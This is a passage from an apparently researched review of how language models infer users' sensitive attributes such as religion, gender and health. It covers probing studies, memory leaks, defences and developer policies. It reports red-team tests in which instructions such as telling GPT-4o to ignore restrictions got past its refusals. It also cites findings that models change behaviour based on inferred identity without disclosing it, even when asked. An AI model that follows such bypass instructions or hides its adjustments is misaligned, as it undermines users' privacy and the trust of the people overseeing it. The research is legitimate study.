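Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built probes for age, gender, education and social class. They first had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user played someone with an assigned attribute, such as an adolescent. They gave each conversation to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is". At that point, each layer of the model represents the text as 5,120 numbers, x₁ to x₅₁₂₀. The probe computes

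p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. During training, the weights w change until p is high for conversations with adolescents and low for the others. On conversations that the researchers had held back from training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the attribute.

Those scores are weaker evidence than they appear. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the task without a language model, using only the frequency of words, word pairs and short strings of letters in the conversations. This method scored between 91% and 98%. The role-played users' wording evidently revealed their attributes, so a probe could succeed even if the model had inferred nothing about them. The paper notes that Llama 2 may still form a picture of its user, but the accuracy figures can't establish that it does.

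Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, avoid part of this problem by studying what a model would conclude about a user, whether or not it is true. They worked with three small open models and about 58,000 texts, nearly half of them real conversations with chatbots. The method has three steps:

1. The researchers show the model a conversation and ask multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the user's income is low, middle or high.
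2. They compress the model's activations from that conversation into 128 numbers.
3. They insert those numbers into a second copy of the model, which has not seen the conversation, and adjust the compression until the copy gives the same answers as the first.

The second copy has no other information about the conversation, so the 128 numbers must contain whatever information its answers were based on. Probes trained on these numbers had F1 scores of 0.66 to 0.68. By contrast, probes trained on planted statements about the user scored at least 0.98 on similar statements but no more than 0.43 on ordinary conversations. Researchers may therefore learn little about ordinary use from probes that work well on artificial clues.

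All three models also assumed by default that the user was male, European, middle-income and apolitical, though with low confidence for most of these attributes. These defaults partly match those Panda and colleagues found, but may simply reflect the conversations in the sample.

Religion appears less often in this research. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) includes it, along with country of origin, in a case study that traces which parts of a model produce a guess. The user mentions one fact, such as lifting weights at the gym, and the model has to fill in an imaginary Wikipedia infobox about the user. The paper calls this set-up "relatively contrived", since it forces the model to state a belief that it might never have used.

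### Guesses that change the answer

Chen and colleagues also used their probes to alter the model's activations. When a user asked about travelling to Hawaii, Llama 2 first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers shifted its representation of the user towards low social class, it answered that there were no direct flights. Across 30 questions for each attribute, another model correctly identified which version of the user an answer was meant for at least 93% of the time. This is better evidence that the model represents the user internally than the accuracy scores are, because a word count can't change a model's answers. However, the researchers altered the activations strongly, and the effects may be much weaker in ordinary conversations.

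Panda and colleagues looked for the effect without altering any activations. They compared a model's normal answer to a question with its answers when told the user was a man or a woman. In the three models they tested, the normal answer was slightly closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. The differences were small, and the topic of the question could explain part of them. If a question about childcare leads a model to guess "female", telling it the user is a man might prompt unusual remarks about fathers, making that version less like the normal answer.

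A user's identity can also affect whether a model helps. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, most of them after a short introduction from an invented user. The model refused to argue for conservative positions 76% of the time for liberal users and 44% of the time for conservative ones. For liberal positions, the rates were 40% and 68%. The model also treated fans of some American football teams as more conservative than fans of others, roughly in line with the politics of those teams' supporters. The experiment is old, and ChatGPT wrote the introductions, so they were probably full of stereotypes. It still shows that a model can act on a political opinion that the user never stated.

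A model's guess about the user's intentions can be useful for safety. When Holmov and colleagues changed one model's internal estimate of whether the user meant harm, the model refused the same harmful requests less often. Changing its estimate of the user's gender had no comparable effect. Trying to remove every inference about users could therefore weaken a model's safeguards.

According to Holmov and colleagues, a 2026 study by the research lab Transluce found that frontier models change their behaviour based on who they infer the user is, but seldom disclose it. Earlier research that Neplenbroek and colleagues cite found that models don't disclose such adjustments even when asked.

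### Messages that reveal what an assistant remembers

In *InferPriv*, the study behind the hotel example, Huang and colleagues built 950 cases from ten invented users, ten sensitive attributes and ten routine tasks. Six of the attributes were health conditions, two were religions (Judaism and Islam) and two concerned money. Each user's memory held 27 everyday statements plus three that pointed to one sensitive attribute. The researchers measured leaks only on tasks the assistant could complete without using that attribute.

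The table gives the share of cases that leaked the attribute. In the last two columns, a case counts as a leak only if a second model guessed the attribute from the reply on its first attempt, rather than within three, and the figures are corrected for lucky guesses.

| Model | Named outright | Named outright, with privacy instruction | Guessed from the reply | Guessed, with privacy instruction |
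|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.9% | 23.5% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 0.0% | 16.6% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 2.9% | 53.7% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 14.7% | 59.7% | 33.4% |

The privacy instruction was to avoid oversharing and include only the details the recipient needed. It reduced both kinds of leak, though indirect leaks fell by a smaller proportion. It hardly affected the assistants' usefulness. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, met all the user's requirements in 94.8% of cases with the instruction and 95.1% without it. Giving GPT-6.1 Sol more time to reason did not reduce indirect leaks with the instruction in place.

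Deleting the name of the condition from the memory made almost no difference either. With the privacy instruction, the second model guessed correctly in 20.6% of cases when the memory mentioned insulin and glucose monitors but not diabetes, and in 21.0% when the memory could also include the name. A filter that searches stored data for the names of off-limits attributes would therefore do little to prevent these inferences.

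The test probably overstates the risk of any single message, because one leak in five replies was enough to count. The prompt also told the assistants to accommodate the user's needs, which encouraged them to volunteer special arrangements. But a hotel that exchanges several messages with an assistant gets several chances to guess. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) found that someone who repeatedly questions a personalised assistant can work out what it has stored about the user from the choices it makes, even when it has stored a summary instead of the user's own words.

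### What a refusal removes

Of the four senses of "infer", a refusal prevents the stated guess and any record that would have copied it. The model still represents the attribute internally, and that representation still shapes its answers without being mentioned. Holmov and colleagues add that suppressing the statement may make the guess harder to inspect. These limits apply whether the developer's list is universal, strictest-common or locally adaptive.

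### How two weak clues become a confident guess

A refusal also leaves the clues available for other people to combine. In an invented example, 10% of 20,000 office workers are Muslim. During Ramadan, 30% of the Muslims and 5% of the others turn down lunch invitations. The same percentages, 30% of the Muslims and 5% of the others, keep Friday lunchtimes free throughout the year.

| | Muslim | Not Muslim | Share who are Muslim |
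|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,000 | 18,000 | 10% |
| Turn down lunch during Ramadan | 600 | 900 | 40% |
| Also keep Friday lunchtimes free | 180 | 45 | 80% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result more quickly. The odds start at 1 to 9. Each clue is six times as common among Muslims as among others, so each one multiplies the odds by six:

1/9 × 6 × 6 = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80%, so one in five such guesses would be wrong. Neither clue alone makes the guess more likely than not to be right, but together they make it fairly likely.

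The calculation assumes that, within each group, people who show one clue are no more likely to show the other. Somebody who goes to the gym every lunchtime would show both, so the second clue would probably add less. The result also depends on the share of workers who are Muslim. If that share were 1%, the same two clues would raise the probability to just 27%. A model that doesn't know which country a colleague works in could therefore be far too confident, or not confident enough.

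Each clue is a proxy for religion, and a manager has ordinary reasons to know both. If the manager asks a model when the colleague is free for meetings, a helpful answer mentions Friday lunchtimes. Forbidding the model to infer religion doesn't change that answer, and forbidding it to infer lunch habits as well would make it useless for planning meetings.

### How well defences work

People can try to protect themselves by rewriting their text before they post it. Staab and colleagues tested a commercial tool that removed names, places, dates, ages and similar details from the Reddit comments. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%, even though the tool had removed every place name it detected. The tool worked best where people had stated an attribute openly. On the labels the researchers had found hardest to work out, accuracy fell by only about eight percentage points,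 because slang and local habits remained in the text.

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined more precise rewriting with added text that leads a model to refuse the request. On open models, the combination cut the accuracy of inferences from about 50% to under 5%. On closed models, only the rewriting was possible, and it helped less. Rewriting is also limited for attributes with few possible values, because a model that has to choose between two answers will often guess the writer's sex correctly even if the new text gives no hint of it. A refusal avoids this, but it would also hinder legitimate uses such as bias audits.

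Rewriting is also only a partial defence against identification. Desai and colleagues found that paraphrasing a text with AI leaves clues in its content, and that deleting old posts doesn't remove them from models already trained on them. People are poor judges of what needs changing. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) showed snippets of text to 240 Americans, who were only a little better than chance at anticipating what a model could infer.

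All of these defences depend on the writer acting first, so they can't help a colleague whose messages a manager has already pasted into a chatbot. In that case, the developer has to provide the defence. Of those that researchers have shown to work, instructing the model to abstain takes the least effort.

For assistants with memories, Huang and colleagues suggest giving the assistant only the memories a task requires, or having a second model remove revealing details before a message is sent, but they tested neither idea. The first seems more promising because an assistant can't leak a diagnosis it never received. However, the study of personalised assistants found that reducing the influence of stored information can also remove the personalisation users want.

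### Attributes and countries missing from the tests

The experiments cover only a small part of the national lists. None of them tests caste, trade union membership, Chinese household registration or unknown parentage. Those that include race or ethnicity use American categories. Panda and colleagues offered only "Black" and "white", and Li and colleagues added Asian-American and Latin-American users. *InferPriv* covers two religions, neither of them Hinduism or Sikhism. Chen and colleagues dropped non-binary people from their gender probe, partly because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

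Most of the text in these experiments is in English, and much of it comes from Reddit. Panda and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in other languages and cultures. These questions may also be understudied. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from the past decade and found that fewer than 8% dealt with inference, leaks by assistants or the gathering of scattered personal details.

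These gaps make the results hard to apply in countries such as India. A model trained to decline questions about race in English might still answer a Hindi question about someone's *jati*, or caste community, and none of these experiments would have detected that.

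## The rules that AI developers and earlier global services adopted

Companies that serve many countries have already had to decide which personal attributes their products may infer. Their published rules show what they found workable, which may differ from what is best for the people whose attributes are inferred, since a company can copy a regulator's list just to avoid a fine. Some of these rules describe how a model should answer, while others bind only the company's customers.

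### What GPT-4o declined to guess from a voice

OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, could process speech directly instead of reading a transcript, so it could detect clues that were not in a speaker's words. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model's safety document, separates guesses about a speaker that the audio alone could support from those it could not.

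| | Audio could not support the guess | Audio could plausibly support the guess |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's term | ungrounded inference | sensitive trait attribution |
| Attributes | race, socioeconomic status or occupation, religious beliefs, personality, political attributes, intelligence, appearance, gender identity, sexual preference, criminal history | accent, nationality |
| Trained response | refuse | answer with a hedge |
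| Example | refuse to rate a speaker's intelligence | say that the speaker sounds British, "based on the audio" |

OpenAI gave these attributes as examples, so neither list is complete. It scored GPT-4o on whether the model refused the unsupported guesses and hedged its answers to the other questions. An early version scored 0.60 and the released version 0.84. About one response in six was still wrong, and the combined score doesn't show whether most of these errors were unsupported guesses or unnecessary refusals.

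OpenAI did measure those two errors separately for a related task, recognising people by their voices. The released model refused to name the speaker in 98% of the cases where it should have refused, but answered in only 83% of the cases where it should have answered, such as when the speaker was reciting a famous quotation.

The list of refusals does not follow any one country's law. It includes intelligence, which none of the twelve equality laws compared earlier protects, and doesn't mention age, health, disability or caste. OpenAI recruited outside testers from 29 countries, but the card describes a single set of rules for all users. The rules follow the principle that a model should not assert what the evidence can't show.

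That principle is attractive, but what a voice can show varies by place. In Northern Ireland, people often treat how someone says the letter H as a clue to religion, because Catholics tend to say "haitch" and Protestants "aitch". Nationality also seems misclassified, since an accent is evidence of where someone learned to speak but only weak evidence of their citizenship.

The principle also gives less protection as models improve. If a later model could reliably infer from a speaker's voice that they were poor, socioeconomic status would move to the second column and the model would give a hedged answer. Many people would mind an accurate guess about their income more than a baseless one.

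### Photographs and newer models

OpenAI was already applying this idea to photographs before GPT-4o. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, from September 2023, covered refusing ungrounded inferences about people in images. OpenAI (2025) later defined these as inferences that the user's text or image doesn't justify, such as answers to "who is more dangerous?" or "what job does she have?" about a picture of a person. Its o3 model refused 99% of ordinary requests for such inferences, and the smaller o4-mini refused 95%. The rates fell to 92% and 81% on requests designed to get round the refusal.

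A rule against ungrounded guesses protects people less as the evidence about them gets stronger, so it doesn't cover many of the guesses that privacy law restricts most. If the woman in the photograph is wearing surgical scrubs, the picture gives some grounds for guessing her job. A turban gives some grounds for guessing that a colleague is Sikh, and a few weeks of the colleague's messages might too.

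OpenAI's caution about voices and photographs also didn't extend to all its text models. When Panda and colleagues tested models with neutral questions, GPT-4.1 Mini almost always guessed, though the later GPT-5 almost never did.

OpenAI has published less about what its newer models guess about people. The image tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) cover hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content, with no score for ungrounded inference. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), for the voice models launched in July, reports that testers tried to make the models identify speakers and their sensitive traits, and that later rounds of testing found the safeguards robust. The card doesn't list the traits or give a score for refusing to guess them. The closest figure is for handling personal data, where the main model scored 0.97 on artificial test prompts, compared with 0.90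 for its predecessor. OpenAI may well have kept the 2024 rules, but an outsider can't check this from the card.

### A privacy rule with no list

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a "formal framework for model behavior". The privacy rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025) requires the model to refuse to give out private or sensitive facts about people, including facts that are already online. The rule doesn't list attributes, and whether something is private or sensitive "depends in part on context". The rule has the highest level of authority in the Spec, so neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override it.

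The examples under the rule are mostly about contact details. In one, the model should give a user in Toronto the mayor's office number but not the mayor's personal one. In another, it should refuse to compile the home addresses and social security numbers of a company's employees. These are recorded facts that somebody could look up, and none of the examples requires the model to infer an unrecorded one.

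Another rule in the Spec, which affects the colleague's case more directly, lets the model transform sensitive text that the user supplies, for instance by summarising, translating or classifying it. In OpenAI's example, the model turns an alumni directory uploaded by the user into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. However, the model should use only what is in the user's text and should not "create or infer missing parts" of disallowed content. If the colleague had written "I'm Sikh" in one of the messages, the model could presumably extract that statement, but guessing from hints alone would seem to go beyond the text. A model could also treat "is this person Sikh?" as a request to classify the messages, though, and no example in the Spec settles the matter.

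The Spec also rules out a "good cause" exception for sensitive content, which makes it stricter than some laws. An employer in Northern Ireland might upload a staff list and ask the model to infer any missing community backgrounds from surnames and schools. The law allows that inference for monitoring, but under the stricter reading of the Spec, the model should refuse.

The Spec's fairness rule covers guesses that the model makes but doesn't state. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to score a proof by a student called Mike, and then the same proof by a student called Maria. Both should get a 5. The rule is closer to equality law than to privacy law, because it allows the model to detect that the names suggest different sexes as long as this doesn't change the score.

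OpenAI has revised the Spec twice since October 2025. In December 2025 it added principles for users under 18. In August 2026 it added guidance on teenagers' relationships with the model and on handling false premises, along with a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The release notes for both revisions also list small edits, but no change to the privacy rule.

### Two adverts for a roommate

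The Spec lists protected groups but not private attributes, and two of its examples suggest how OpenAI chose the groups. In both, a user wants an advert for a "fun and active" roommate in Brooklyn. If the user adds "no white people", the model should write the advert without that line and explain that a racial exclusion would be discriminatory. If the user adds "no parents", the model should include the line, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation.

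The first advert illustrates a ban on hateful content about protected groups, which lists race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability, "etc." The second illustrates a rule against gratuitous abuse, which, unlike the ban, users can override. This advert follows an example in which the model roasts a short, balding professor who asked for it.

Read literally, the US Fair Housing Act prohibits both adverts. It bans housing adverts that state a preference based on race or on familial status, which mainly means living with a child under 18. The act exempts some small buildings from its rules on choosing tenants if the owner lives there, but that exemption doesn't cover adverts.

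In *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v Roommate.com* (2012), a federal appeals court in California held that the Fair Housing Act doesn't apply to someone choosing a person to share their home. That ruling doesn't bind courts in New York. New York City's human rights law protects people with children but exempts people who rent out a room in the home where they live.

Both exemptions apply to race as well as family status, so they can't explain why OpenAI treats the adverts differently. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 comes closer to explaining it, because it prohibits racial discrimination in renting property, has no exemption for shared homes, and doesn't cover family status, although it doesn't mention adverts.

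OpenAI's reason is more likely moral than legal. Most people would find a racial exclusion hateful but would understand someone not wanting to live with another person's toddler. That distinction is reasonable for a shared flat. It would fail if a landlord wanted to put "no parents" in an advert for a whole apartment building, which the Fair Housing Act clearly prohibits. The model would then have to notice that the user was looking for tenants rather than a roommate, and rely on a separate rule in the Spec about complying with applicable laws.

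OpenAI's list of protected groups therefore limits what the model may write against people, and its privacy rule limits what the model may reveal about them. This matches the difference between equality law and privacy law. A developer who used the list of protected groups for both purposes would block guesses about disability but not about a criminal record.

### What customers agree not to do

A usage policy is a contract with customers, so it can forbid uses that the model itself does not refuse. The company enforces it mainly by monitoring accounts and suspending those that break it.

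In 2024, the year the EU adopted its ban on biometric categorisation, Anthropic added a similar ban to its terms for Claude. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* explains that customers may not analyse biometric data to infer characteristics "like race or religious beliefs", and also limits emotion recognition for uses such as interrogation. The EU's ban protects people in the EU, but Anthropic's terms apply to customers everywhere, so a shop in Brazil that used Claude to sort shoppers' faces by race would break them.

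Anthropic's 2025 *Usage Policy Update* rewrote the section on law enforcement in plainer language and kept its restrictions on surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring. The wording is broader for AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* tells customers not to analyse personal information to create profiles based on "protected attributes, sensitive characteristics, or personal circumstances". Ordinary text is personal information, so this rule could cover an agent that reads a colleague's messages and records their probable religion, though it is less clear that one guess in a chat would count as a profile.

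The privacy clause in Anthropic's main policy also deals with obtaining information. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, which archives the April 2026 version, customers may not access private information such as health, biometric or neural data without permission. A manager who already has the colleague's messages can make the guess without breaking this clause, because guessing requires no further access.

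OpenAI has a broad clause that applies worldwide and a more exact list for Europe. Its *Political campaigning restrictions* summarises the worldwide clause, which restricts using OpenAI's tools to classify people by their behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, including by "inferring sensitive attributes". The clause covers text as well as faces, but does not define "sensitive". OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* restates the EU's bans for customers there, including the six characteristics that nobody may infer from biometric data. European customers therefore have a definite list for faces and voices, but must interpret the general clause for everything else.

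Google and Meta rely more on local law. The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy prohibits using personal data or biometrics without "legally-required consent". Meta's terms for Llama 4, which it released in 2025 for anyone to download, prohibit inferring private or sensitive information about people, including their health or demographics, unless the customer has obtained the right to do so under applicable law.

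Such terms stay current because they change with the law. They also leave customers to find out what the law is, and Meta doesn't see what customers ask a downloaded model to infer.

Meta also used an option that the three policies leave out, withholding a model from a region. Its Llama 4 licence does not allow people and companies based in the EU to use the model's image-reading versions, except through products that others build with those versions.

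The differences between companies affect research too. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. It reports that the restrictions varied substantially in how strict and specific they were, with particular complications for security research, computational social science and psychology. A study of bias, for example, may need to make inferences that a usage policy prohibits.

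### Microsoft's face service

Before chatbots could read photographs, companies sold dedicated software for analysing them. Microsoft's Azure Face service labelled each face with attributes such as estimated age, gender and a happiness score. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the labels for emotion, gender, age, smiles, hair, facial hair and make-up. They became unavailable to new customers immediately, and existing customers had a year to adapt.

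Microsoft said it withdrew emotion inference partly because experts don't agree on what emotions are, and because an expression may not mean the same thing across regions, groups and situations. It also cited privacy and the risk that customers would use emotion labels to stereotype people or deny them services. This withdrawal also applied worldwide.

Microsoft made one exception, keeping the features for controlled accessibility uses, including Seeing AI, its app that describes the surroundings to blind people. A sighted person can usually see roughly how old somebody is and whether they are smiling, so the app gives a blind user information that others in the room already have. An employer who runs the same analysis on a thousand recorded interviews gets information that no ordinary observer has. Microsoft distinguished the two cases by purpose, although the attribute is the same in both.

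Removing an age label from a service is much simpler than training a chatbot to refuse to infer age, because a chatbot has no separate label to remove and users can rephrase the question. Customers can also check that the service no longer returns an age. But withdrawing a label worldwide can conflict with a later duty, such as Britain's requirement that pornography sites check users' ages, which they may do by estimating age from a face.

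### Advertising categories

Advertising platforms have made these decisions on a larger scale, because they infer people's interests to sell advertisers access to them. González Cabañas, Cuevas and Cuevas (2018) estimated in *Unveiling and Quantifying Facebook Exploitation of Sensitive Personal Data for Advertising Purposes* that Facebook had labelled 73% of its EU users with at least one potentially sensitive interest, such as a religion or a health condition.

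In January 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, removed thousands of ad-targeting categories related to health, race or ethnicity, political affiliation, religion and sexual orientation. Examples included "chemotherapy", "Jewish holidays" and "same-sex marriage". Meta said these categories recorded what people had interacted with, not who they were. It removed them anyway, which suggests that it expected advertisers to use them as proxies for these attributes.

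The change limited what advertisers could select, but Meta's own system could still predict who would respond to an advert, and that prediction can divide people along the same lines. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job adverts on Facebook and targeted them all at the same broad audience. Facebook delivered adverts for lumber jobs to an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, and adverts for supermarket cashiers to one that was 85% female. The study predates Meta's change, but removing sensitive categories wouldn't have affected the result because the researchers hadn't selected any.

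Google bars advertisers worldwide from targeting personalised adverts by sensitive categories such as health, financial hardship, religious belief, race or ethnicity, or sexual orientation, and adds further limits in certain countries. The worldwide ban also covers marginalised groups, with social castes given as an example, although most Western statutes don't name caste. In 2020 Google announced that in the United States and Canada, advertisers of housing, jobs and credit would also be barred from targeting by gender, age, parental status, marital status or postcode.

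Meta had already made similar changes for American advertisers after civil rights groups sued it and won a settlement in 2019. Google worked on its own limits with the US housing department. Both companies' limits followed legal pressure in the United States. They don't closely match equality law, since Britain also prohibits most age and sex discrimination in hiring but Google's 2020 announcement didn't cover it.

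### Where the rules fit among the three policies

| Rule | What it restricts | Closest policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's voice rules | guesses that audio can't support | universal |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | giving out private or sensitive information | universal, but dependent on context |
| OpenAI's usage policies | classifying people and inferring sensitive attributes | universal, with a separate list for the EU |
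| Anthropic's usage policy | inferring race or religion from biometric data; profiling | universal, with wording close to the EU's ban |
| Google's generative AI policy | using personal data without legally required consent | locally adaptive |
| Meta's Llama 4 terms | inferring sensitive information without a legal right | locally adaptive |
| Microsoft's face service | labels for emotion, gender and age | universal, with an exception for accessibility |
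| Meta's and Google's advertising rules | targeting by sensitive categories | universal, with extra limits in some countries |

None of these companies adopted a true strictest-common policy, which would have meant adding dress from Turkey's list, unknown parentage from Saudi Arabia's and household registration from China. Anthropic took the more limited step of applying a restriction much like the EU's to everyone. Legal scholars call this pattern the Brussels effect, after Anu Bradford's account of how companies adopt EU standards worldwide because making one product is cheaper than making two. Under this approach, a company follows only one demanding regulator, so its list of restricted attributes doesn't grow with every new market.

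The rules that adapt to local law are all contracts, probably because a contract can refer to "applicable law" and leave the details to the customer's lawyers. A model has to answer within seconds, often without knowing where the person in question lives. Companies that wrote rules for a product's own behaviour mostly chose a single list, and added local limits where they could tell which country an advert was aimed at.

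### Whether companies kept their rules

Some of the best evidence about enforcement comes from advertising, where outsiders can buy adverts or record the ones they see. In 2014 Canada's privacy commissioner reported on a man who had searched for devices to treat sleep apnoea and then saw adverts for them on unrelated websites. Google's policy already prohibited targeting based on health. The commissioner found that some advertisers were doing it anyway and that Google's monitoring had not stopped them. Google agreed to improve its checks.

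The Markup, an American news site that investigates technology, found in 2021 that Google had stopped employers and landlords from showing adverts only to men or only to women, but still let them exclude people whose gender was "unknown", a group that included non-binary users. In 2022 it reported that Meta still let advertisers target many interests closely related to the ones it had removed. A company can enforce its restrictions exactly as written and still allow the targeting they were meant to prevent.

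For chatbots, the most direct independent test is by He, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o recordings of 12 public figures, made after its training data ended, and discarded any clip whose speaker the model could identify from the transcript alone. GPT-4o refused to name the speaker in only 1.5% to 16.1% of the remaining clips, depending on the person. When it answered, it was right every time for Donald Trump and 11.5% of the time for the poet Ocean Vuong.

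OpenAI itself reported 98% correct refusals. Both results can be accurate, because He and colleagues used instructions that bypassed the model's training, and OpenAI doesn't describe its test as adversarial. But businesses that build on the model routinely write such instructions, so the lower figures matter to anyone relying on refusals to control what deployers do.

The researchers also tested emotion recognition, using 174 clips of actors sounding happy or angry. They told GPT-4o to refuse if the setting was a workplace or school, then asked it about the emotions of a client talking to a paralegal and told it to ignore any restrictions. It refused 43.1% of the time when given a clip, and always when given only a transcript. The researchers count the other answers as failures, but the European Commission reads the EU's ban as protecting staff and not customers, so the ban might not cover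 a client's emotions. GPT-4o recognised 84.6% of the happy clips it responded to but only 48.3% of the angry ones, when guessing between the two options would score 50%.

In a third test, the model used a speaker's voice without being asked to infer anything from it. The researchers had 43 synthetic voices say "I consider myself a great construction worker" and asked GPT-4o whether to promote the speaker. It recommended promotion for 13 of the 20 male voices and 8 of the 23 female ones. When the job was make-up salesperson, it recommended 9 male voices and 6 female ones. The numbers are small, and some variations of the prompt produced little or no gap. Still, a rule against stating a speaker's gender would have made no difference, because the model never stated it.

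He and colleagues recommend giving a model only the information its task requires. For the promotion decision, a separate program could transcribe the recording and pass on the text, so all 43 voices would produce the same input. The transcript would still contain whatever the words reveal about the speaker. It would also omit the tone of voice, which a helpline's assistant might need to notice that a caller is in distress.

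## Surveys of which inferences people accept

Researchers have asked ordinary people which inferences they mind. The answers depend on the attribute, who will use the guess, and for what purpose.

### Reactions to guesses from people's own chats

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 American ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their own conversations. Each participant uploaded their chat history to a tool that extracted facts, such as a request for help with a sick note, and then drew inferences from them, such as that the user felt under pressure to work while ill. The tool sorted these inferences into six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. In each category, participants rated one inference they had picked themselves and, from the rest, the one the tool had classed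 as most sensitive. This produced 215 ratings.

Participants rated their comfort at 4.0 out of 5 on average and reported more curiosity than distress, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Inferences they found intrusive but expected had an average comfort rating of 3.17, compared with 1.74 for those they found both intrusive and surprising. Participants often objected less to the content of an inference than to how the system could have made it.

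Wrong guesses bothered people at least as often as accurate ones. Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences they considered inaccurate and 15 they considered accurate. One participant called an accurate inference about legal records related to gender identity "a little bit of a violation" given the political climate. One of the inaccurate inferences came from a job description that a participant had pasted into a chat, where the tool mistook a detail for a fact about the participant. A model could make the same mistake when a manager pastes in a Sikh colleague's messages, and conclude that the manager is Sikh.

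Participants also rated three possible uses of each inference. The table gives average comfort out of 5 for all the inferences and for the categories they were most and least willing to share.

| Who would use the inference | All inferences | Interests | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers, to target adverts | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
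| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

Participants were more comfortable with the AI company using inferences about their relationships than with advertisers using inferences about their interests. A list of attributes alone can't reflect that preference because it omits who uses the inference. Monteiro and colleagues also conclude that banning whole categories would restrict too much, because opinions varied so much within each one.

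Participants mostly wanted controls more specific than a refusal to infer. They wanted to correct wrong inferences and keep some accurate ones from being passed on. Some wanted inferences from a single task to expire when it ended, and one said the company "always must ask" before sharing anything with third parties. The researchers propose showing users each new inference with the messages behind it, so they can accept or reject it. They acknowledge that constant requests for approval could burden users.

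The averages are rough because the study had only 18 participants, mostly young and all regular users of ChatGPT. To protect privacy, the researchers saw an inference only if the participant chose to share it, so the study can't show how people felt about guesses at their religion compared with guesses at their health, for example. Participants were also judging inferences about themselves, in a tool that let them see the evidence. A colleague whose messages somebody else uploads would not have that access.

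### Predicting what a model can infer

People can avoid revealing an attribute only if they know which words reveal it. Wang and Feamster tested whether people know this, using 32 artificial online comments that each revealed one of eight attributes, such as age, income or occupation. Each of their American participants read four comments and rated how likely a model was to infer each attribute.

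Participants recognised the attribute that a comment gave away in 48% of cases, compared with 40% expected from random answers. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. In one comment, the writer said that people "respected me driving them around more" after the writer turned 30, from which a model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. Only 8% of participants recognised the attribute in all four comments (about 3% expected from random answers), and 14% missed it in all four (about 13% expected). Frequent chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots.

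The researchers then told participants which attribute each comment revealed and asked them to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer that attribute. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. Most people paraphrased, which tends to leave the clue in place. Making the text vaguer or more general worked better. One comment was about a ghost in the Munich Residenz, a former royal palace. ChatGPT's rewrite mentioned "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, so a model could still infer Munich. One participant prevented the inference by writing about a "local ghost story spot" and an executed man.

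After learning what each comment revealed, 44% of participants were at least slightly concerned about all four comments they were given, and 28% were not concerned about any. Concern hardly varied between the eight attributes tested. This is only weak evidence that people don't rank attributes, because the eight did not include religion, health or sexual orientation, and the comments were about invented people.

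### Whether countries agree

The best evidence from several countries is about inferences from faces. *Attitudes Toward Facial Analysis AI* (Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 4,468 people in Argentina, Japan, Kenya and the United States. Participants read about a fictional company whose software analysed portraits, either to choose adverts for social media users or to select job applicants. They rated their agreement that the software could justifiably make each of eight inferences, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), and explained their ratings. The table gives the averages across all four countries for six of the inferences, leaving out age and gender.

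| Inference from a face | Adverts | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Trustworthy | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Beautiful | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Skin colour | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Emotional expression | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Wearing glasses | 2.7 | 3.5 |

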